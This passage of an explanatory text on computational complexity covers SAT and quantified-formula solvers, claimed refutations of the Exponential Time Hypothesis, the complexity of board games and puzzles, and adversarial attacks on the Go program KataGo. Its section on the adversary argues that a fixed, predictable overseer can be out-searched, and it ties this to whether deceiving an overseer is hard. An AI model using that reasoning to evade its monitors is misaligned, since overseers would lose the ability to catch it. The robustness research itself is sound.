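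For the 2026 competition, SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* planned for between 300 and 600 formulas, so its counts do not compare directly with those of 2025. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group behind the parallel winner, gives these results:

| Track | Solved | Time limit per formula |
|---|---|---|
| One processor core | 276 | 5,000 seconds |
| 32 cores | 300 | 1,000 seconds |
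| 800 cores | 301 | 200 seconds |

The last entry had five times as much total processor time as the second but solved only one more formula. Solvers finish most formulas quickly, and extra hardware barely helps with the rest.

Better methods have helped more. The single-core and 32-core winners both look for symmetries, as in the pigeon example. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026), in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*, describe how the parallel winner simplifies a formula in several stages and then runs many solvers at once that share learned clauses. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* had AI agents rewrite five solvers from 2024 over dozens of rounds, and the resulting solvers beat the human-designed winners of 2025. The 2026 rules gave AI-generated solvers their own category.

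Solvers still fail on many formulas. *SAT-ACT* (2026) ran the well-known solver CaDiCaL on the 1,200 formulas from the main competitions of 2023 to 2025. CaDiCaL solved 768 of them, or 64%, within 5,000 seconds, and using a trained neural network to guide its choices raised that total by a net five formulas.

### What quantified-formula solvers manage

Solvers for quantified formulas often treat the formula as the game between Tara and Fred. Suppose Tara sets her variables first and Fred then sets his. One method uses an ordinary SAT solver to propose a move for Tara, then looks for a reply by Fred that makes the formula false. If it finds one, Tara's next move must beat every reply found so far. The process ends when Fred has no reply that makes the formula false, or when Tara has no move that beats all the replies found. This may take exponentially many rounds, but it often takes only a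 few, because a few of Fred's replies can be enough to rule out all of Tara's losing moves.

The latest comparison is *The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026). In the standard clause format, the winner solved 154 of 306 formulas (50%) with a limit of 900 seconds per formula, and all the eligible solvers together solved 188. In a format that keeps more of the original structure, the winner solved 222 of 376 formulas (59%), and all solvers together solved 297.

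These shares are lower than the 82% for SAT, but the extra quantifiers account for only part of the difference. The quantified solvers also had less than a fifth of the time, and the organizers removed new formulas that every solver could handle. Quantified solving is also a less mature field. The organizers disqualified six of 19 solver versions for giving the wrong answer on a single Connect Four formula, whose correct answer they established with a checked proof. Raising the memory limit from 8 to 128 gigabytes made little difference.

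On the other hand, most of the quantified formulas are much smaller than the largest SAT formulas that solvers handle. If quantifiers cost as much as the theory suggests, the deepest formulas should be the hardest. The new formulas in the clause format, which the organizers first tried with up to 300 seconds per solver, do not fit that pattern:

| Source of the formulas | Alternations | Average variables | Chosen formulas | Unsolved by every solver in the trial |
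|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between product configurations | 1 | 428,000 | 16 | 9 |
| Probabilistic reasoning | 1 | 1,600 | 30 | 0 |
| Automatic design of controllers | 2 | 62,000 | 40 | 12 |
| Connect Four | 6 to 24 | 2,000 | 64 | 6 |
| Other games | 10 to 72 | 13,000 to 19,000 before simplification | 68 | 9 |

No solver could solve some of the formulas with only one alternation, yet most of the games with dozens of turns were solved by at least one solver. Peyrer and Pulina found no strong correlation between a formula's difficulty in this format and its size or number of alternations. Of the two hardest families in the other format, one had between 36 and 110 alternations and the second had only one.

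Depth may matter less than expected because the opponent's options are narrow in many real games. In the Connect Four formulas that start from an empty board, only about 26 of 2,000 variables belong to Fred. The rest cover Tara's moves and the bookkeeping of the board. The configuration formulas have one alternation but about 10,000 "for every" variables. Narrow options cannot be the whole explanation, since the controller formulas have about five "for every" variables each and are still difficult.

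So quantifiers seem to make solving harder in practice, but these results provide no evidence that each extra turn adds a steady amount of difficulty. A cleaner test would use the same game positions but replace the perfect opponent with a known, fixed one, which would turn each quantified formula into a SAT formula.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theorists also want to know how fast the worst case grows. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. If c were 1/100, every hundred extra variables would double this minimum. Under a stronger version, the best possible exponent approaches n, the exponent for exhaustive search, as the permitted clause length increases.

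The algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026 refuted both versions, as did another that Anthropic published independently. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, and that the proof has a formal version in Lean. Computational Complexity explains that OpenAI's algorithm handles clauses of any fixed length and counts the solutions as well as deciding whether one exists.

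Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one form of the OpenAI algorithm with a three-variable example. The formula is (x or y) and (y or z), and five of its eight settings are solutions. Because the two clauses share y, a program can't just count the solutions of each clause separately and multiply, which would be much faster than trying every combination.

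The algorithm therefore replaces y in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz, where T can vary. It scores each clause as 1 if true and 0 if false, with in-between values for mixtures. For each setting of the variables, it multiplies the clause scores, and then it adds up the products. In this example the total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only z, so the formula splits into a part with three solutions and a part with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so the total at T = 0 is 5, which is the correct count.

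A real formula has many links to cut, and its total is a more complicated polynomial in T. The algorithm chooses values of T at which the formula nearly splits, computes the total and its rates of change there, and reconstructs the value at T = 0. The hard part is doing all this with less computation than exhaustive search. A second method in the same preprint gives the slightly better bound, whose exponent is of order n·log log n/√(log n).

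This exponent saves time very slowly. Ignoring constants and taking logarithms to base 2, it is the following multiple of n:

| Variables | Exponent divided by n |
|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.97 |
| 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶, about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 0.5 |

OpenAI's preprint uses natural logarithms, which give about 0.71 at a million variables, but the exponent also includes a constant factor that the preprint does not state. Dias and Lima calculate that if this constant were 3, the bound would beat exhaustive search only beyond about 10¹²⁶ variables. They also find, from the details of the proof, no guaranteed speedup on formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable until the number of variables and clauses takes a billion binary digits to write.

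Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the version of the algorithm with the best bound is exhaustive search until formulas reach 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 decimal digits. It therefore tries every setting on any formula that fits in a computer's memory. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same "grid" type as Anthropic's gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

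Ordinary solvers routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, for which taking 2ⁿ steps would be infeasible. They could already do this when theorists believed the hypothesis, and its refutation has not made them faster.

### What replaces the hypothesis

Hundreds of theorems showed that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, a particular problem has no algorithm faster than a stated bound. Most still hold with slightly weaker bounds. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It holds that no algorithm solves SAT for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. An algorithm with an exponent of L^0.99 would refute it, but the new algorithms don't, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any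 fixed positive power of L.

Brunner and colleagues prove that this hypothesis is equivalent to the same claim about 3-SAT with n variables in place of L. They also show that if a reduction from 3-SAT increases the size by only a constant factor, the target problem inherits the exponent n^(1−ε), and if the reduction squares the size, the exponent becomes n^(1/2−ε). The older hypothesis gave n and √n in the same cases.

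Distinctions as fine as that between n and n·log n disappear. To recover some of them, Szeider has proposed a separate hypothesis about choosing one person from each row of a k × k grid so that the k people chosen are all friends with one another. It holds that no algorithm does much better than trying all kᵏ = 2^(k·log k) choices. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers other results from the weaker assumption that no algorithm finds k mutual friends among n people in time F(k)·nᶜ, with the same power c for every k.

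The speedup itself also seems to fail for some other problems besides the travelling salesman problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of choosing points in a network so that they form one connected piece. The natural way to express connectedness takes about n·log n variables, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the saving.

### Quantified formulas after the refutation

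The new algorithms do help with some games that have very few turns. Suppose Fred sets half the variables of a 3-SAT formula and Tara then sets the other half. A program can try each of Fred's 2^(n/2) moves and run one of the new algorithms on the remaining formula, so the total exponent is about n/2 instead of n. This speeds up only the last turn, so it doesn't help when the players set one variable at a time.

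The method works because a count of solutions is one large sum, which is a polynomial of moderate degree in T. It is hard to extend to longer games because the natural translation of "for every" is a product of two cases, and each such product can double the degree. After 50 of them, the degree could be 2⁵⁰ times larger, and reconstructing the polynomial would take correspondingly many values. Whether a cleverer translation could avoid this appears to be an open question.

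A hypothesis about TQBF that Lijie Chen, Ron Rothblum, Roei Tell and Eylon Yogev used in 2023 has also not been refuted. As Brunner and colleagues describe it, the hypothesis is that, for some positive constant c, no randomized algorithm solves TQBF in 2^(L/(log L)ᶜ) steps. A faster SAT algorithm cannot refute this, because SAT is only the one-player case. If the hypothesis holds with a small enough c, October's result implies that the exponent in the running time is larger for two players than for one, though at the known bounds the difference appears only in formulas too large to write down.

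## Hex, chess and Go

Theorists have encoded Tara and Fred's formula game in many games that people play for fun. Each of these reductions shows that the game used for the encoding is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. The easiest reduction to follow uses the place-naming game.

### From formulas to Generalized Geography

Generalized Geography replaces the place names with points and arrows. Under the usual rules, given in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026), a token starts on a marked point, and the players take turns moving it along an arrow to a point it has not yet visited. A player who cannot move loses. In the word game, each name would be a point, with an arrow to every name that begins with its last letter.

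Take the statement "for every x there is a y that makes (x or y) and (not x or not y) true", which is true because Tara can set y to the opposite of Fred's x. The reduction turns each variable into a diamond of four points: a top, a "true" side, a "false" side and a bottom. The token enters at the top and leaves at the bottom, and the side it passes through is the variable's value. The whole network for this statement has 16 points:

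| The token is on | Arrows lead to | Who moves |
|---|---|---|
| Start | x-top | Tara |
| x-top | x-true or x-false | Fred |
| x-true or x-false | x-bottom | Tara |
| x-bottom | y-top | Fred |
| y-top | y-true or y-false | Tara |
| y-true or y-false | y-bottom | Fred |
| y-bottom | Clause choice | Tara |
| Clause choice | Clause 1 or clause 2 | Fred |
| Clause 1, "x or y" | "x" or "y" | Tara |
| Clause 2, "not x or not y" | "not x" or "not y" | Tara |
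| "x" | x-true | Fred |
| "not x" | x-false | Fred |
| "y" | y-true | Fred |
| "not y" | y-false | Fred |

Crossing a diamond takes two moves and reaching the next takes a third, so the choice of side passes from one player to the other. After the last diamond, Fred picks the clause he thinks is false, and Tara picks the part of it she thinks is true.

Suppose Fred sends the token through x-true and Tara replies with y-false. Fred picks clause 2, and Tara picks "not y". The only arrow from there leads to y-false, which the token has already visited, so Fred cannot move and Tara wins. If she had chosen y-true, Fred would still have picked clause 2, and both of its parts would have been false. If she then picked "not x", Fred would move to x-false, which is unused, and Tara would lose because her only arrow would lead to x-bottom, which the token had already visited.

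The same thing happens for every formula. A true part leads back to a used point and leaves Fred stuck, while a false part leads to an unused side and leaves Tara stuck one move later. If all the clauses are true, Tara can pick a true part whichever clause Fred chooses. If any clause is false, Fred picks it and Tara has only false parts to pick from. So Tara wins the Geography game exactly when she wins the formula game. If one player sets two variables in a row, a dummy variable between them keeps the turns in order. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs about a thousand points, so the translation is fast, and Generalized Geography is PSPACE-complete.

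According to *Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine and Hearn, 2001), Thomas Schaefer proved the first version of this result for a game, suggested by Richard Karp, in which the players use up arrows instead of points. David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser then proved it for the version above and used Geography to show that Go is PSPACE-hard. To carry the network over to a real board, the designer has to build "wires" and "choices" out of stones and keep crossing wires from interfering with each other. Demaine and Hearn note that the pattern for a crossing has often been the hardest part of such proofs.

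### Easy games with an opponent

If the token in Geography can travel either way along the lines, deciding which player wins is in P. When the points can be divided into linked pairs, the first player wins by always moving the token to the partner of its current point. Whatever unused point the opponent then moves to, that point's partner is also unused, so the first player never gets stuck. Fast algorithms for finding pairings also settle the cases where the points can't all be paired this way.

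Nim is another easy game. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winner can be found by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above another. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against good play. Otherwise that player can win by making the number of ones in every column even. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1. The calculation is quick even for heaps with millions of counters.

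Both games have counterparts to Tara and Fred, two players with opposite aims who choose their moves freely. An opponent therefore doesn't make a problem hard unless the rules can also encode arbitrary formulas, and a small change to the rules can determine whether they do.

### Hex and Othello

Hex players take turns colouring the cells of a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to join two opposite sides of the board with a chain of their colour. When the board is full, exactly one player has such a chain, so there are no draws.

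John Nash proved that the first player in Hex can always win from an empty board. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could colour any cell, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra cell of one's own colour is never a disadvantage, and if the strategy calls for the cell already coloured, any other cell will do. Both players could then force a win, which is impossible. The argument proves that a winning strategy exists but does not show how to construct it, and nobody has found an efficient one for boards of every size.

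It is hard to determine even which player wins from an arbitrary Hex position. Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan proved in 1976 that a version of Hex on arbitrary networks is PSPACE-complete, and Stefan Reisch proved the same for the normal board in 1981. In the network version, players colour points. Demaine and Hearn describe a version in which players colour the lines between points as closely related, but that game is in P. It becomes PSPACE-complete if the lines have directions.

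In Othello, each move places a disc and flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. An n × n board starts with four discs, so the game lasts at most n² − 4 moves, which is short enough to put it in PSPACE. Shigeki Iwata and Takumi Kasai showed in 1994 that it is also PSPACE-hard, which makes it PSPACE-complete.

### Why chess is harder than Hex

A stone in Hex never moves, so the game has to end, but chess pieces can return to squares they have left. The simplest example of a game whose moves can be undone is Peek, which Stockmeyer and Chandra proved EXPTIME-complete. A box holds a stack of parallel plates with holes in them. On each turn, a player slides one of their own plates in or out, or passes. The first player to line up a hole through every plate wins.

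Each plate is like a true-or-false variable that its owner can keep changing, whereas Tara and Fred set each of their variables only once. A hundred plates have 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, and a forced win may take an exponential number of turns. By the alternation theorem, that extra length can raise a game from PSPACE to EXPTIME.

Aviezri Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. Each side has one king, and the numbers of queens, rooks, bishops and pawns grow with the board. The positions in the proof are nothing like those in ordinary games. Bläser and Czerner quote Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's remark that players would struggle to reach them from any reasonable starting position. J. M. Robson proved EXPTIME-completeness for Go under Japanese rules in 1983 and for checkers in 1984.

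These results depend on rules that casual players hardly notice:

| Game | Rule that limits play | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, Othello | The board fills up | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess, checkers | A draw after polynomially many moves without progress | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess, checkers | None | EXPTIME-complete |
| Chess, checkers | No position may occur twice | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Go, Japanese rules | No immediate recapture in a ko | EXPTIME-complete |
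| Go, Chinese rules | No position may occur twice | Unknown, between PSPACE-hard and EXPSPACE |

In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side with no capture or pawn move. James Storer proved that chess with a generalized version of this limit is PSPACE-complete. Chess without the limit provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, but for chess with the limit, that claim depends on the conjecture that P differs from PSPACE.

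The next rule in the table bans repeated positions, which guarantees that the game ends. Robson proved in 1984 that this ban makes chess and checkers EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. It contains EXPTIME, but nobody knows whether it is larger. Under the ban, whether a move is legal depends on every position that has occurred so far, not just the current one, and the list of those positions can be exponentially long.

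### Go and repeated positions

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. A ko is a position where the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. Japanese rules forbid immediate recapture, which prevents endless repetition in a single ko but not in a cycle through three kos. A game stuck in such a cycle has no result, and Bläser and Czerner note that this happens occasionally between professionals. Chinese rules ban any repetition of a whole-board position, a rule known as superko.

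Robson's method for chess and checkers does not work for Go, and he left Go under Chinese rules open. Demaine and Hearn explain why his proof for Japanese rules cannot be reused. In that proof, all changes on the board happen in kos, so they can all be reversed later. The positions therefore form an undirected graph, and play without repetition on it is undirected Geography, which is easy. The graph is exponentially large, but the pairing algorithm takes only polynomial time in its size, so the problem stays in EXPTIME.

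Bläser and Czerner have made the first progress in more than forty years on the complexity of Go under superko. Under this rule, a game in progress consists of a position and its history. They supply the history in compressed form, as a circuit that identifies positions that have already occurred, so the legality of any move can be checked in polynomial time. They prove that deciding whether Black can win is EXPSPACE-complete when the input includes this circuit, and that the positions in their proof can arise in real play. The question is still open when the input is only a position, or a position with an ordinary list of earlier ones.

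Superko also matters on boards small enough to solve. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) found that on a 4 × 7 board Black wins all 28 points under the simplified repetition rules of earlier solvers, but wins by only 12 points under superko. Superko also slows solvers down. They normally save the result of each position and reuse it when the position recurs, which is unsafe if the result can depend on the moves that led to it. One earlier solver took 3.3 seconds on a 4 × 4 board under the simplified rules and 1.1 hours under a form of superko.

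Much of that work is avoidable. Suppose a solver has proved that White wins from some position, and it reaches the same position by another path. If one of Black's moves is now illegal because it would repeat an earlier board on the new path, the proof still holds, because Black has only lost an option. The main danger is that White needs a move that would repeat an earlier board. Kharma and Schintke's solver checks for this and two rarer problems before reusing a proof, which cuts the search by a factor of about 6,000 compared with reusing results only when the histories match. It solved 5 × 5 Go in 16 minutes on six processor threads, while the previous best solver took 5.25 hours.

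### One board of one size

None of these theorems applies to a board of standard size. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, David Eppstein's annotated list of such results, points out that ordinary chess has only a finite number of positions. In principle, a program could look up the best move in an enormous table.

Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred about the finite game from the general theorem. In *Winning Ways*, Elwyn Berlekamp, John Conway and Richard Guy wrote that asymptotic results reveal little about how hard it is to find good strategies, and they called the positions in hardness proofs "degenerate". Eppstein answers that a hardness proof rules out a learnable trick that would give perfect play and spoil the game. He adds that the proof gives some reason to think the game on the original board is hard too, in a less well-defined sense.

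A ladder in Go is a run of capture threats that zigzags across the board. Beginners learn in their first weeks to see how one will end, but Marcel Crâşmaru and John Tromp proved that deciding whether a ladder ends in a capture is PSPACE-complete in general. The hard ladders look nothing like the ones beginners meet, which supports the argument in *Winning Ways*.

Checkers and Othello are the largest popular board games that anyone has solved:

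| Game | Possible positions | Class of the general game | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, 8 × 8 | About 5 × 10²⁰ | EXPTIME-complete | Draw (2007) |
| Othello, 8 × 8 | About 10²⁸ | PSPACE-complete | Draw (2023) |
| Chess, 8 × 8 | Roughly 10⁴⁴ | EXPTIME-complete | Unknown |
| Go, 19 × 19 | About 10¹⁷² | Depends on the repetition rule | Unknown |

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues ran dozens of computers, on and off, from 1989 to 2007 to solve checkers. They worked backwards from the end of the game to build a database of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, and forwards from the opening until every line they needed reached the database. The forward search took about 10¹⁴ calculations, far fewer than the number of possible positions in checkers. To prove that White can draw, a program must consider every move by Black but only one good reply by White,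 so it can skip most positions. The proof therefore covers only the starting position and leaves many others unanalysed.

Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, puts the number of possible Othello games at about 10⁵⁸. His solution uses the same principle of ignoring moves that cannot affect the outcome. It includes a complete drawn game, and if either player departs from that game at any point, his software can play the other side and guarantee at least a draw.

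Checkers is in the higher of the two complexity classes, yet it was solved sixteen years earlier. At these board sizes, the number of positions mattered more than how the difficulty grows with the size of the board.

### Beating people without perfect play

Programs reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without solving either game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading Go professionals Lee Sedol by 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie by 3–0 in 2017. Its successor AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi given only the rules.

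*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes how AlphaZero learns by playing many games against itself. For any position, AlphaZero's neural network estimates who will win and gives a probability for each possible move. Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to explore the more promising lines of play. After each batch of games, the trainers adjust the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of each game. The better network then improves the search in the next batch.

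The program becomes very good at the positions that arise when it plays itself, and these are similar enough to the positions in games against strong humans that it beats those players. This process does not prove that any move is correct.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, played a match against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), from a Guangzhou newspaper, reports that he had a handicap of two extra stones, worth about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while he had five hours plus overtime. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) reports that he also won the deciding game, by 11.5 points. As a rough measure, the match puts the best humans playing normal Go about two stones below KataGo under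 those time limits.

### The worst opponent

A match measures strength against a usual opponent. A perfect player would also have to do well against the worst one. Suppose two Go players take each colour equally often, under scoring that rules out ties. A perfect player would then score at least half against anybody. For any other player s, let w(t, s) be the share of games that an opponent t wins against s. The exploitability of s is

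max over all opponents t of w(t, s), minus ½.

A player's exploitability is the amount by which the best possible opponent's win rate against it exceeds one half. It is zero for a perfect player and at most one half. Nobody can compute it for full-sized Go, because that would require the best possible opponent, but any opponent that wins more than half its games against the player gives a lower bound.

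Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out to find such an opponent for KataGo, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, with three changes to the usual method:

1. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves.
2. When its search reached a turn of KataGo's, it asked KataGo's own network what KataGo would play. It could query the network freely but could not read its internal weights.
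3. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary exploited a loophole in the computer scoring rules that KataGo used. It scattered a few stones in KataGo's territory, which stopped the territory from counting under those rules. KataGo then passed too early, the adversary passed as well, and the game ended. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

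The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program and found a much deeper weakness. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the pattern. The adversary builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but takes none of them, and the adversary captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

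KataGo's search strength is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already well above the best humans at 4,096 visits, but the new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. This puts KataGo's exploitability at 0.47 or more out of a possible 0.5. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

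The adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat easily, but it beats KataGo, which beats the amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. Before this, there was some reason to expect such cycles to fade as players improve. A ranking based on normal games would not have revealed this one.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. On a public Go server he won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Shin needed a two-stone handicap to win his match against a later version of KataGo. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

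According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat top Go programs by playing chaotically, as if they knew nothing about the game, and that he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this. No one has tested the attack on the version of AlphaGo that beat him, but it has worked on enough similarly trained programs to make his claim plausible.

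### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after more training, along with two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the defender trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the new defender. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The idea was that local processing might make it hard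 to recognize a large ring. New or retrained adversaries beat all three:

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did have some effect. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained against the arms-race defender with under 5% of that defender's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The strongest attacks therefore took more compute, but the attacker that won 42% had still used only about a quarter as much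 as the defender.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, such as a longer ring or a smaller group inside it. People hardly notice these differences and defend against each version just as easily, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because superko forbids it. This happens even though KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids.

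The vision transformer result rules out local processing as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that meets only copies of itself has little reason to explore odd strategies that its copies never try. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge on strategies that nobody can exploit, but real training stops far short of that. Both teams suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, but this may not be enough by itself. In a comparison that did not involve Go, reported in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), newly trained exploiters succeeded between 90% and 96% of the time against frozen agents from three two-player training methods. One of these methods used a varied population of opponents, called a league, and it did no better than the others.

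### What the adversary had to solve

The theorems about Go and chess concern a player who must win against every possible reply. KataGo's adversary had an easier problem, because it faced one opponent with a fixed strategy and could determine in advance what that opponent would do in any position. Finding a best response to a known strategy is a one-player search, with the opponent as part of the environment. If the game is short and the opponent's strategy is a known, fast procedure, the problem is in NP, like the version of the formula game in which Tara knows how Fred will move.

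KataGo reacts to every move with great skill, yet a weak player beats it. An opponent's ability to react is therefore not enough to put a task in the higher class, which is a serious problem for the inference that deception must be harder than science because an overseer reacts. The task would be harder if the opponent reacted well to everything, or if the attacker could not predict its reactions.

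The attack depended on practice against a copy of KataGo that never changed. The same adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that have the same weakness but that it had never trained against. Pelrine, who understood why the attack worked, adapted it himself and beat Leela Zero. A human opponent who loses a large ring once is likely to watch for the same attack in the next game. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that similarly update while an attacker is still learning.

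## Sudoku, Rush Hour and Sokoban

Some single-player puzzles are as hard as Hex. The number of moves a solution can take separates them from Sudoku.

### Sudoku and short solutions

Generalized Sudoku uses a k² × k² grid divided into k × k boxes, and the newspaper puzzle is the case k = 3. Checking a filled grid means comparing it with the printed clues and looking for repeated numbers in every row, column and box. A 9 × 9 grid has 27 of these groups and a 100 × 100 grid has 300, so the check is fast and the problem is in NP. Takayuki Yato and Takahiro Seta proved in 2003 that it is NP-complete, building on an earlier result about Latin squares, which have the same rule for rows and columns but no boxes.

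In *Constraint Logic*, Demaine and Hearn describe Sudoku as a bounded puzzle because every move uses up a limited resource. Each move in Sudoku fills an empty cell, and each jump in Peg Solitaire, which is also NP-complete, removes a peg. A solution can't have more moves than there are cells or pegs, so a list of the moves is a short certificate.

A standard 9×9 Sudoku is easy for a computer. It translates into a SAT formula with 729 variables, one for each combination of cell and digit, and an ordinary solver finishes it in a fraction of a second. A well-known cartoon in a 1979 textbook shows an employee excusing his failure to solve an NP-complete problem by pointing to all the famous experts who have also failed. Fortnow argues in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that this is no longer a good excuse, and that NP-completeness is now a reason to try other approaches.

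### Puzzles that use nothing up

In Rush Hour, cars and trucks fill a square car park. Each can only drive forwards or backwards, and the player has to get one particular car to the exit. In Sokoban, a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. In a sliding-block puzzle, the player slides rectangular pieces around a tray to get one of them to a certain place.

In Rush Hour, a car that has moved forwards can move back again, so play does not use up a limited supply of moves. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner stays there, but the keeper can still push the other boxes around for a very long time. The shortest solution to either kind of puzzle may have exponentially many moves, so a list of them is not a short certificate.

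Sokoban, Rush Hour and sliding-block puzzles are all PSPACE-complete on boards of unlimited size, which puts them in the same class as Hex. Joseph Culberson proved this for Sokoban in 1997 by laying out boxes and walls that imitate a computer with limited memory. Gary Flake and Eric Baum used a similar approach for Rush Hour in 2002. Hearn and Demaine proved it for sliding blocks in *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems*, answering a question Martin Gardner had raised some forty years earlier. Their proof works even if every piece is a domino and only one piece has to reach its target. They also showed that Sokoban remains PSPACE-complete without any interior walls.

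Sliding-block puzzles become easy when every piece is a single square, as in the 15-puzzle. A quick calculation with the order of the tiles and the position of the gap shows whether one arrangement can lead to another. Finding the *shortest* solution on an n × n board is still NP-hard.

Real puzzles are much smaller than the boards in these proofs. A complete search of the standard 6 × 6 Rush Hour board in 2006 found that the hardest starting position takes 93 single-square moves to solve. Sokoban was harder for programs. None solved all 90 levels of the standard test collection until 2020, when Yaron Shoham and Jonathan Schaeffer published one that did.

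### The Tower of Hanoi

A long solution does not by itself make a puzzle hard. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time, never onto a smaller one, until the stack is on another peg.

Before the largest disc can move, the other n − 1 discs must all be on the spare peg. Afterwards they have to move again, on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then

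T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1,

and since T(1) = 1, this gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. With 64 discs, at one move a second, the job takes about 585 billion years.

But finding these moves requires no search. The smallest disc moves on every odd-numbered turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each even-numbered turn uses the only legal move that doesn't involve it. One can even work out which disc moves on a distant turn without making the earlier moves, by counting the zeros at the end of the move's number in binary and adding one. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disc. Deciding whether the puzzle has a solution is also trivial, because it always has one.

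No known rule solves the hard puzzles without search. The player may have to make an exponential number of moves and also find out which ones lead to a solution.

### Savitch's theorem

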